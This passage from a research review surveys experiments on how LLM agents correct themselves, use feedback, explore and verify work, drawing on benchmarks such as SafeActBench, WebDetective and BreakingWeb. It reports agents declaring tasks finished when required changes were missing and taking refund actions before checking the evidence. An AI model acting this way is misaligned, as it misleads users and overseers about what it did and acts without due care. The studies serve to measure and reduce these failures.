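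The one-turn scores also gave the wrong ranking. Google's text-bison-001 scored 11.5% on SQL, slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 at 10.5% and GPT-4 at 9.1%. After ten turns, text-bison-001 reached only 12.9%, GPT-3.5 reached 47.3%, and GPT-4 was far ahead of both. The models differed greatly in how well they used the results of their queries, which the one-turn test did not measure.

The scorer's stop signal may also account for some of the gain. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 used ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and acting, and decided for itself when it had finished. It scored 58.7% on SQL, which was higher than with the stop signal. On Bash it scored 20.5%, compared with 46.5% with the stop signal and 34.5% with a single turn. The ReAct prompt differed in other ways too, so the stop signal may not explain all of these differences, but the results suggest that it mattered much more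 for Bash than for SQL.

### Later replications and reasoning models

Since GPT-4, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models seem to correct themselves better than the ones Huang and colleagues tested. The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) describes OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as noticing and fixing their own errors without being prompted. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by inserting errors into partly written solutions and letting models continue. Every model recovered at least some of the time, and R1 was the only one whose accuracy did not fall meaningfully. Recovering from an inserted error is not quite the same as reviewing a finished answer, but the blanket claim that models can't correct their own reasoning is no longer true.

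*Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models high-quality outside feedback over several rounds on a range of reasoning tasks, but their scores levelled off below what the feedback should have allowed. Changing how the models sampled answers reduced this shortfall but did not eliminate it, and its cause remains unknown.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) paired "student" models with "teacher" models and allowed up to ten attempts per problem. The experimenters also varied what the teacher knew. On mathematics problems, the teacher had either no extra information, the final answer or the full solution. A teacher that knows the answer may give some of it away, and a higher score then partly measures how well the student uses hints. Good teachers helped, but results depended most on which model was the student.

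*TEC* (2026) is closer to a web task, since it compares people and models that search for answers over several trials. The best model system got about as many questions right on the first trial as people did. After a failed first trial, people recovered on 74.5% of questions and the system on 50.0%. People tried quite different searches, while the system mostly reworded its earlier ones. The system used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

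Interaction doesn't guarantee success for newer models either. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), models had to explain puzzling situations by questioning a judge for up to 20 turns. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the six models tested, solved 14 of 46 puzzles. The experiment had no one-answer condition, so the result doesn't show how much the questioning helped.

*Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) moved part of the deduction into a tool. Its agents played a game in which players combine clues and then make an accusation. The tool kept a table of the remaining possibilities, and the agents played substantially better with it, partly because they no longer built on unsupported guesses. But they often waited several turns after the solution was available before making their accusation.

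### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers published the best-known result of this kind about reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step: Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Models had to write out their solutions without running code.

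Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Datatechvibe's *Apple Says AI Models Collapse When Facing Hard Puzzles* reports that R1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to fail at five disks in Tower of Hanoi. As puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models faced the same fundamental limits as the standard ones.

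Critics replied that the puzzles measured something else. In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits, that the models sometimes acknowledged this in their answers, and that some of the other puzzles had no solution. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. A Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks needs at least $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 31 moves for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Even without an output limit, accuracy would collapse as small errors compounded. A model with 98% accuracy per move and independent errors would solve the five-disk puzzle in 53% of attempts and the eight-disk puzzle in 0.6%.

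Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) made the objection most relevant to agents in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They call the collapse an "agentic gap", meaning that the models could reason about the puzzles but lacked the tools to carry out the solution. When they gave GPT-4o and o4-mini tools, the models' behaviour ranged from simply executing a procedure to noticing and correcting mistakes. Other researchers reran Apple's puzzles with a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. With proper use of these tools, reasoning models consistently beat their standard counterparts, including on the large puzzles where both had previously failed.

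A Python interpreter gives feedback, but it also executes the solution. The model only has to write a short program, and the computer produces the 1,023 moves. Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so the model may remember the program from its training data. A model that succeeds with Python and fails without it can therefore find or recall a method but can't carry it out over hundreds of moves.

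Shojaee and colleagues' own work provided some evidence for this distinction. When they put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, as Dubach recounts in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*. If the models had only lacked a method, supplying one should have helped. Dubach also reports the software engineer Sean Goedecke's objection that these puzzles test the ability to follow an algorithm more than the reasoning that mathematics requires.

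Part of the original claim still holds. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had models solve Tower of Hanoi in stages, and through dialogue between agents, so that they did not have to write the whole solution at once. They still failed on larger puzzles, so output limits can't be the whole explanation. The reasoning models of mid-2025 seem to have been unable to execute long procedures reliably in text. That limits an agent without tools, but it is weak evidence about what an agent can do with a computer.

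### Whose capability the improved score measures

If GPT-4 fails a puzzle alone but solves it with feedback from VAL, it isn't obvious what deserves the credit. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, would first ask whether a human or a program prompts the model to try again, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem. When a human who knows the answer keeps prompting until the model reaches it, Kambhampati credits the human. Valmeekam and colleagues compare such cases to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

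Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) build this view into a design for planning systems in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The model proposes plans, translates them into a form that other programs can read, and helps users fill in missing details. External critics then check each plan, and any guarantee that it is correct comes from them. Kambhampati and colleagues regard the model as a source of ideas and do not credit it with an ability to plan or verify plans.

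The improved score still depends heavily on the model, although that division is right about the guarantee. VAL checks plans but can't write them, and it was just as accurate on the disguised puzzles, where GPT-4 mostly failed. One way to measure the model's contribution is to replace the model and keep everything else the same. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with LPG, a conventional planning program that repairs a draft plan until it works. LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, 15.8 from an empty plan and about 20 from a random one. GPT-4's plans shortened the search, but LPG could solve the puzzles without them. On the SQL tasks, by contrast, GPT-4 scored about 60 percentage points higher than text-bison-001 with the same database and the same stop signal, so the difference came from the model.

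Whether the same help will be available on the job matters more for judging what an agent can do in practice. The clinic's site rejects invalid slots for every agent, but someone who already had an answer key wouldn't need the model. The SQL experiment included both kinds of help. Any real database returns the results of an agent's queries, but it can't show whether those results answer the user's question.

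## Experiments that test the parts and then the whole task

GPT-5 completed most of the belief tasks that it had failed when they were posed as questions. Studies that score both the component skills of a task and the whole task usually find the opposite, that agents pass the parts but fail the whole. As early as 2023, agents did far worse on the CompWoB benchmark's chains of two to eight simple web tasks than on the individual tasks. Compounding errors explain some of this gap, but a whole task also requires skills that tests of the parts usually leave out, such as deciding when there is enough evidence to act, using earlier results in later steps, and noticing when an action has failed.

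### Judging an action and carrying it out

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in simulated business software, such as customer service, healthcare and smart-home systems. In one example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent should find the charge, confirm it is a duplicate and check it qualifies for a refund.

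In 86 of the cases, the agent only judges a proposed action and answers "allow", "block" or "defer". In 131 cases, it must look up the evidence itself and take exactly one action. In another 175, it must investigate and then do nothing, and in 264 it must take two or more actions, either in a fixed chain or in a branching order. Lin and colleagues ran each of five models in a harness associated with its own family and in Inspect, a harness all five shared. The table gives the percentage of cases that each model and harness combination got right, averaged over three runs.

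| Model and harness | Judge a proposed action | Investigate, then do nothing | One action | Chain of actions | Branching actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 96.5 | 58.9 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 94.2 | 59.4 | 47.3 | 55.3 | 60.6 |
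| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 83.7 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 94.2 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 54.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 77.9 | 44.0 | 31.3 | 22.0 | 41.7 |

Eight of the ten combinations judged over 90% of the proposed actions correctly, but none got more than about 61% of the single-action cases right. Compounding errors can't be the main reason, because most combinations did about as well on cases with several actions as on cases with one.

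The scoring explains much of the gap. An agent succeeds only if it gets all the required evidence before it acts, so an agent that refunds the right charge without checking that it was a duplicate still fails. When agents acted in the single-action cases, they acted too early 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the combination. When they completed the investigation first, they succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations. The agents could therefore carry out the actions well but often failed to check first. Scoring only whether the right refund went out would probably have produced higher scores, but an agent that skips the check will also refund charges that aren't duplicates.

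Similar scores can also come from different problems. GLM-5.2 scored almost the same on single actions in both harnesses, but in ZCode it acted too early in 66% of cases. In Inspect it acted too early in 29% and never acted in another 37%.

The agents had judged different cases from the ones they carried out, so Lin and colleagues also turned 100 of the single-action cases into questions. Each question contained all the evidence and a valid proposed action. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect answered 95% correctly and completed 52% of the same cases as tasks. GLM-5.2 answered 97% correctly and completed 28% in Inspect, and answered 99% correctly and completed 33% in ZCode. An agent that always answered "allow" would have scored 100% on these questions, but all three combinations also rejected all 24 additional actions with invalid details. The gap is therefore real, but the tasks also required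 agents to find the evidence and work out the action themselves, and the two versions defined success differently.

### A control with the same proposal in both versions

Lin and colleagues therefore ran a more balanced comparison. They turned 33 single-action cases into 99 scenarios, three per case. In the first, the proposed action was valid and the agent should allow it. In the second, the proposal contained a plausible but wrong detail and the agent should block it. In the third, a decisive record was missing and the agent should defer. Each scenario was presented both as a question with selected evidence and as an interactive task in which the agent had to retrieve the evidence. The proposal was the same in both versions. Only the final decision counted, and an agent that always answered "allow" would score 33.3%.

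Of the six combinations that completed every scenario, five did better on the questions, by 5 to 22 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did better on them, by 8 and 11 points in its two harnesses, although some of its scenarios were missing. Infrastructure failures left too few results for Qwen3.8-Flash.

The exception was GLM-5.2 in Inspect, which scored 83.8% interactively and 73.7% on the questions. But 23 of its outputs on the questions and one in the interactive version were invalid and counted as wrong. Without these, it got 73 of 76 questions right (96%) and 83 of 98 interactive scenarios (85%), so the advantage reverses. Leaving out invalid outputs also nearly removes the largest gap in the other direction. Claude Opus 5 in Inspect scored 94.9% on the questions and 72.7% interactively, but its scores rise to 100% without 5 invalid outputs on the questions and 96% without 24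 in the interactive version. This correction is rough, since agents may produce more invalid outputs on harder scenarios, but it suggests that both results depended heavily on whether the model followed the answer format.

Most gaps in this control are far smaller than the 43 to 69 points in the 100-case comparison. Lin and colleagues point out that the agents no longer had to work out the action themselves. The agents also no longer failed when they reached the right decision with incomplete evidence, and the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

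### Deciding when the evidence is enough

When a question comes with all the relevant evidence, its writer has already decided what is relevant and when to stop looking. To test how agents make those decisions, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its own family's harness, still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had queried the tool affected by the missing record. They may have been looking for something else, but forgetting to use the tool generally doesn't explain why they acted.

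An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. But the agents acted much less often, in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases, when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. Perhaps the claim drew the agents' attention to the missing record.

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that search for answers. Its benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions that an agent must answer by following a chain of pages in a modified copy of Wikipedia. One question asks for the father of the footballer Kane Cornes. The agent can find his brother, then the brother's stepmother, then her husband, and infer that the husband is Kane's father. The question doesn't mention any of these links, and the benchmark hides each name until the agent visits the page before it.

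WebDetective scores whether an agent has enough evidence separately from how it uses that evidence. GPT-5 lacked sufficient evidence for 21% of the questions but rarely declined to answer. It scored 9% on appropriate refusal, which combines how often a model refused when it should have and how often its refusals were justified. The highest refusal score among the 25 models was 54%, but the model with that score answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly.

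### Using what the agent already has

The models also often answered incorrectly when they had enough evidence. GPT-5 had enough for 79% of the questions and answered 50.5% correctly. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had enough for 72.5% and answered only 21.5% correctly. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The evidence could come from pages the agent had visited or from its own memory. To test memory, Song and colleagues asked for each missing link as a standalone question, for example who Kane Cornes's brother is. Models sometimes answered these correctly but failed to use the same facts in the full task. WebDetective's measure of this forgetting was 18% for GPT-5 and 63% for Qwen3-235B. Averaged over all models, it was about ten percentage points higher than the measure for being misled by irrelevant pages. A narrow test of the individual facts would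 have shown that a model could recall them, but would have greatly overestimated how well it could answer the full question.

Song and colleagues also built a harness that keeps a numbered record of the evidence and checks each proposed answer against it. With this new harness, DeepSeek-R1 answered 25% of the questions correctly, up from 20%, even though the share of questions for which it had enough evidence stayed at 61.5%. The ten extra correct answers could be partly luck, but they fit the idea that the model had trouble using evidence rather than finding it.

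In SafeActBench's longer cases, agents must also use the results of their own actions. For example, a refund produces a reference number that the agent must include when it notifies the customer. Questions that cover only the refund or only the message don't test whether the agent will do this.

### Training on single skills and supplying plans

Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, improved an agent's component skills and then checked whether it completed more tasks. They built MiniWeb, a set of 65 simulated websites with 369 tasks made from 37 skills, such as filtering a list or editing a spreadsheet cell. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, mainly on short runs that each covered one skill.

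On websites not seen in training, the agent's success on single-skill tasks rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. Its success on full tasks barely changed, from 38.7% to 39.2%, and it got worse on three other web benchmarks. The short runs taught the agent to stop early, and their instructions named the skill to use, whereas a full task gives only the overall goal. Preventing the agent from stopping early was not enough to fix the problem.

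Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that adding a planner helped. They used the untrained version of the same model to divide each task into single-skill instructions, which the trained version carried out. Together they completed 58.1% of the full tasks, compared with 45.2% when the untrained model did both jobs. The skill training therefore raised the completion rate by half a percentage point without a planner and by about 13 points with one. A tester could not have known which gain to expect from measuring the skills alone, even perfectly.

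In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) supplied the plan instead and tested how well models carried it out. Their 104 tasks ran on live websites. A model turned experts' notes on each task's essential steps into a readable plan, and the researchers corrected the plans by hand. Even with these plans, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, claude-haiku-4.5 completed 29.2% and gemini-flash-2.5 completed 17.3%. About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to a page that didn't exist. All three models are small and cheap, and gpt-5-nano also judged whether the tasks were complete, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how stronger agents would perform.

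Aghzal and colleagues also compared gpt-5-nano's plans with the human ones, in effect a narrow test of planning. When the model planned in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, its plans directly matched 67.7% of the human steps and omitted only 2.2%. When the agent could revise its plan once after running into trouble, the revised plans matched only 59.0% of the human steps and omitted 14.5%, but the agent completed substantially more tasks with them.

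The agent's planning scored worse on the narrow test, possibly because a revised plan could continue from the middle of the task and leave out steps the agent had already completed. The agent had also seen the websites by then, so it could drop steps that wouldn't work there. But revising the plan also gave the agent another attempt, so better planning may not account for all of the improvement.

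### Noticing that an action failed

The clinic's website shows an error message when the agent picks the wrong slot. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a site is less helpful. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, runs each of 519 tasks twice on simulated websites, including an email service and an online shop. The first run uses the ordinary site, and the second adds an obstacle that a competent user could overcome, such as a temporary error, a misleading label or a message confirming a change the server never made.

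BreakingWeb labels each obstacle with the main skill needed to overcome it: identifying the right element, planning, keeping track of progress, backtracking, patience, exploration or verification. The online documentation for *PrimBench* describes what appears to be the same benchmark under another name, with the same 519 tasks, seven skills and 29 types of obstacle. It lists no authors and includes no results, so BreakingWeb is the source to rely on for evidence.

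PrimBench's documentation also makes the stronger claim that each obstacle isolates a single skill. Yin and colleagues use the skill labels only to organise the obstacles, because recovering from one obstacle may take several skills. In one of their examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro submits a return to an online shop, receives a false confirmation and ends the run without checking the order. This obstacle is labelled backtracking, but the agent's mistake was failing to verify the result.

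Obstacles lowered success rates by an average of 22.9 percentage points for six agents that read the page as text. Human participants attempted 140 of the tasks, and their success rate on the first attempt fell by 10.0 points. In 75% of the agents' classified failures, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. Of the runs that each agent declared finished under these conditions, 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the agent.

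False confirmations were especially damaging, and agents failed 70% of the runs that contained them. These are the silent errors that limited the benefit of retries in the earlier calculations. Agents usually end these runs themselves, so Yin and colleagues doubt that a larger step budget would help much. They recommend that agents check the state of the site before finishing.

### Failing a part and completing the whole

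To detect an agent that fails a part but completes the whole, an experiment must score both and allow the whole to succeed without the part. Slater and colleagues did this for each item, so they could count GPT-5's 74 reversals. Some of the other experiments also contain such cases, but none shows that feedback from the environment caused one.

MiniWeb's main score counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every required skill, so an agent cannot fail one of those skills and still complete the task in the same run. The run records nevertheless show how an agent could do badly on a test of one skill and still complete a task that seems to require it. All ten untrained agents were worse at dragging and drawing than at any other family of skills, but when they set a slider exactly, they often used the arrow keys or typed in the value. A test of dragging would therefore have underestimated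 how well they could use the slider.

SafeActBench's strict scoring has a similar effect. An agent that skips a check fails even if it gets the right result. The single-action cases end after one action, so an agent can't learn from a rejection and try again. The 100-case comparison also left little room for reversals, because no combination got more than five questions wrong.

In the balanced control, GLM-5.2 in Inspect made ten more correct decisions interactively than on the questions, so it must have failed at least ten scenarios as questions but got them right interactively. The most likely explanation is that the questions were a poor test of its judgement, since 23 of its 26 wrong answers to them were invalid outputs.

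WebDetective gives a clearer example, in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered 48 of the 200 questions correctly but had sufficient evidence for only 32. At least 16 correct answers therefore came without sufficient evidence. Song and colleagues' search score also credits 15 other questions in which the agent apparently combined a short search with information from memory. They had checked that the questions could not be answered from memory, but they used a different model for that check.

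BreakingWeb provides many more examples if failing the version with an obstacle counts as failing a part. When Yin and colleagues added the obstacle, each agent failed between 40% and 68% of the tasks that it completed on the ordinary site. Chance can't explain most of these failures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 30% of all tasks went from success to failure, and only about 2.5% went the other way. An agent that never verifies its work can still complete a task on a site that saves every change correctly, so failing a test of verification is weak evidence that it will fail the ordinary task.

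## Experiments that vary how much an agent explores and retries

In BreakingWeb, agents often declared a task finished when it wasn't, and Yin and colleagues doubted that a larger step budget would help. One way to check is to make the agent continue after it says it has finished. Shen and colleagues did roughly this and compared the result with letting the agent think longer before each action.

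### More steps or more thought

The agent used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 62 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with its own shop, forum, map and code-hosting site. The agent could take up to 30 actions per task, but most tasks need only about six, so a higher limit would probably have changed little. In the first condition, the harness instead prompted the agent to think again each time it said it had finished, and the agent could either confirm its answer or keep acting. In the second, the harness made the agent reconsider up to four times before each action. In the third, the agent proposed three, five or seven actions at every step and took the most common one.

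The agent completed about 23% of the tasks without a final check. Adding one raised this to at least 28%, while longer thinking or voting gained less than three percentage points for the same amount of computation. The agent changed its action only 15% of the time when the harness made it think longer before acting, mostly to reorder subtasks, but it changed course about 25% of the time when prompted to check its finished work. In one run, the agent had stopped as soon as the address book displayed the right address. When prompted to check, it recognized that the task was to change the address and went back to do so.

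Five points on 62 tasks is only about three tasks, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Besides extending the run, the check suggests to the agent that it may have stopped too early. Shen and colleagues plausibly attribute the gain to new information from the site, but in the address-book run the agent corrected itself by rereading the task. With too many checks, success on the map tasks fell, and the agent sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, as GPT-4 did when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its own work.

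Shen and colleagues then trained the same model on its own successful runs and varied how many actions it could take per run during training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the full WebArena set (812 tasks) and on WebVoyager (427 tasks on real websites).

| Limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| 10 actions | 59.1 | 23.8 |
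| 30 actions | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

Training with a limit of 30 actions from the start made the agent explore aimlessly and do worse on WebVoyager than it did with no training. Shen and colleagues saw why in a smaller experiment with a limit of 20. Some early runs succeeded despite a lot of random clicking, so the agent learned to go back and try random links. When trained with a limit of five, the agent stopped early, even when it later had many more actions available.

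When the limit rose during training, the agent first learned to do short tasks and then began to search and backtrack. In one task, the agent had to find the baking temperature for an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. Early in training, it kept returning to the first recipe it found. Later, it left one recipe because of a pop-up it couldn't close and another because it didn't include a temperature, and then found one that met all the requirements.

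The rising limit gave a better average but much worse results on some sites. The agent trained with it completed 57% of the tasks on a recipe site, up from 26% without training. On Amazon it completed 48%, compared with 74% for the agent trained with ten actions, and on GitHub 45% compared with 71%. These figures are rough because there are only about 33 tasks per site. In the run records, the agent sometimes left for a search engine when the site's own filters would have worked, which may be one reason for the losses. More exploration also did not teach it to check its answers. It once found a project from 2021, noted that the task required one from 2022, and still submitted it.

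### Returning to an earlier page

A web agent that has gone wrong can spend many steps getting back to an earlier page. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *WebRollback*, tested a harness that lets it return in one step. After each action, the model judges the new page and decides whether to continue. If not, it picks any earlier page from the run, and the harness reloads that address.

They compared rollback with a one-way agent, which had only the usual "go back" button, and with best-first search, which scores each page and moves to the highest-scoring one. On WebVoyager, with a budget of 16 steps, Llama 3.3 70B completed 38.1% of tasks one-way, 39.8% with best-first search and 44.3% with rollback. Qwen2.5-72B completed 49.6%, 48.0% and 51.9% respectively. The gain for Qwen was smaller than the variation between its three runs, but rollback also came first on another benchmark of live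 websites and with two OpenAI models.

The rollback agents took about as many actions as the one-way agents, so they didn't succeed simply by acting more. Zhang and colleagues counted 19% of one-way runs as needing to recover from an error, compared with 7% of rollback runs. Best-first search switched pages more often than rollback, partly because a page on the right path may show no sign of the goal and so get a low score. Rollback also requires the model to judge the page after every action, and this extra reasoning may account for some of the gain.

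Zhang and colleagues also varied the step budget on 100 tasks, using smaller models they had trained on a larger model's runs. With eight steps, the three strategies did about equally well. As the budget rose to 32, the agents that could return to earlier pages improved faster than the one-way agent. So extra steps help more when an agent can get out of a dead end, and two agents that perform equally well under a tight budget may differ under a looser one.

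Rollback works only when reloading a page undoes the mistake. At the clinic, returning to the list of slots would not cancel a booking that the site had already accepted.

### Running out of steps

A low step limit can also hide an agent's ability to correct itself. In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini on 75 everyday tasks in 25 Android apps. Each model attempted each task twice, once with only a text description of the screen and once with a screenshot as well, and each run was limited to ten steps.

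The two models had almost the same success rate, 29.3% for GPT-4o and 31.3% for o4-mini, but they failed in different ways. GPT-4o tended to persist with its errors. o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, more often backtracked from its errors, which used up steps. Ten of o4-mini's 150 runs ended at the step limit, compared with at most one of GPT-4o's.

The experimenters expect that a higher step limit would help o4-mini, but they didn't try one. It would have raised o4-mini's success rate to at most 38%, the rate if all ten runs that reached the limit had succeeded. The true figure is probably lower, since some of those runs reached the limit because the agent was repeating itself. Many other failures had nothing to do with the limit. In about 41% of all runs, the agent couldn't read or operate some part of the app, and the experimenters stopped the run early. The limit matters more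 for interpreting the scores. The two success rates alone give no reason to think that one model corrects its mistakes more than the other.

### Learning from a failure or just trying again

Extra attempts alone can raise a success rate, as they did for GPT-4 on the puzzles. To find out whether an agent also learns from its failures, an experimenter needs to compare it with one that makes the same number of attempts but doesn't learn from them.

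Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*. After a failed run, their agent, built on Qwen3.6-27B, reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. The harness uses these to train an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the model's original weights unchanged, and the agent tries again with the adapter loaded. If it fails again, the harness removes the adapter, and the original model, told that an earlier attempt failed, makes a third and final one.

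On browser tasks, the lessons made no visible difference. Kansal and colleagues chose 100 tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web exercises such as handling an email inbox, excluding types that the model nearly always completed. The agent completed 42 on its first attempt. The learning loop raised the total to 54, but three independent attempts with no learning (pass@3) raised it to 55, so the extra attempts are enough to explain the rise.

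The lessons helped more on GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that agents answer with web search and other tools. The first attempt got 38.8% right, three independent attempts 49.7%, and the learning loop 55.8%. The loop used 2.1 attempts per question on average, while the original model needed six to do as well. The results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were closer to those on MiniWoB++, with the loop scoring 66.3% and repeated attempts 65.3%.

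The clearest evidence of learning comes from questions the agent had not seen before. Kansal and colleagues took lessons from the agent's failures on GAIA's easiest questions and applied them to 86 harder ones. The agent got 35 right without help, and retrying the ones it missed with an old lesson raised the total to 44. Retrying without a lesson would have raised it to only 37.

At the clinic, by contrast, the agent's only record of its mistake is the text in its history. When Kansal and colleagues put the lessons into the prompt instead of an adapter, the agent scored about ten points lower on GAIA, below the score for three plain attempts. The loop starts only after a grader, a user or the agent's own check detects a failure, so errors that none of them detect go uncorrected.

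Trained lessons seem to lead to more repeatable success than lucky retries do. Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had failed and gave it each one three more times, with up to two attempts each time. With the stored lesson, it succeeded all three times on 18.9% of the tasks, compared with 9.7% without it. Most of the difference came from GAIA, and only a single task came from Terminal-Bench.

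### Exploration before the task

All of these agents explored while trying to complete a task. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured exploration separately. The researchers placed models in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. They gave the models no task, only an instruction to find out as much as they could in up to 100 actions. For each world, they had listed places, objects and possible interactions that a good explorer should discover, and they scored each model on its coverage, the share of that list it found.

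Another agent then received a written summary of each model's exploration and had to complete tasks in the same world. This agent always used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, so any difference in its success should reflect the quality of the summary.

| Explorer | Actions used in the laboratory | Coverage of the laboratory | Average coverage of all three worlds | Change in later success, in points |
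|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63 | 32% | 22% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 88 | 29% | 29% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 34% | 31% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 39% | 49% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 89% | 90% | +8.6 |

Llama 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 used almost the same number of actions in the laboratory, but Claude discovered more than twice as much. The number of steps an agent takes is therefore a poor measure of how much it has explored. The weaker models often repeated the same few actions or stopped early.

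The second agent did slightly worse with notes from the three small models than with no notes. Ye and colleagues suggest that incomplete notes distract it. But the losses are small, and the figures for Qwen2.5-7B are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for that model using its own notes, so it isn't clear which agent did the tasks. In a further experiment in the household, notes from an explorer limited to ten actions also lowered the second agent's success, even when Ye and colleagues had trained the explorer to explore.

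Qwen3-4B explored less after the usual training, which rewards only completed tasks. Its average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. When Ye and colleagues also rewarded coverage in some of the training runs, the model completed more tasks, even without a separate exploration phase. In failed runs, the agent trained only on tasks repeated actions 63% of the time and never recovered from an error, while the agent also trained to explore repeated actions 25% of the time and recovered from 20% of its errors. An agent's success rate on familiar tasks may therefore rise while its ability to cope with an unfamiliar site declines.

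### Finding hidden rules

Exploration matters most when the agent isn't told the rules. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces four environments whose rules the agent can discover only by acting. In one, the agent has to turn on a set of lights, but each switch may affect several lights or work only when certain other lights are on. The agent sees which lights are on after each action and can take up to 200 actions. The other three environments involve trading shares, running a power grid and repairing a software installation.

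Of more than 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best on the lights, switching them all on in 44% of its attempts, while human participants succeeded in 82% of theirs. When Xu and colleagues told the models the rules, the strongest ones succeeded almost every time. They could work out what to do from known rules but often couldn't discover the rules. A narrow test that states the rules in the question would not have revealed this weakness.

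Xu and colleagues examined 47 of Gemini's failed runs, some of which had more than one fault. In 38, the agent settled on an inadequate strategy without testing alternatives properly. In 27, it saw the relevant evidence but failed to use it later, and in 13 it kept repeating actions that the environment had rejected. Poor planning played a part in only two. For most models, further steps added little to success after an initial period of exploration.

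The harness may have contributed to the memory failures because it kept the agent's past actions and the environment's responses but deleted the agent's earlier reasoning. An agent that had ruled out a theory at step 20 would have to rule it out again from the record at step 100. Gemini did better than humans on the power grid, though, succeeding 30% of the time compared with their 25%.

### ARC-AGI-3

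ARC-AGI-3 combines most of these problems in one benchmark, and scores on it have changed quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released it in March 2026. Its predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are narrow tests. Each question shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The agent has a few numbered actions and must find out what they do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that at least two people solved each of the 135 games without special training.

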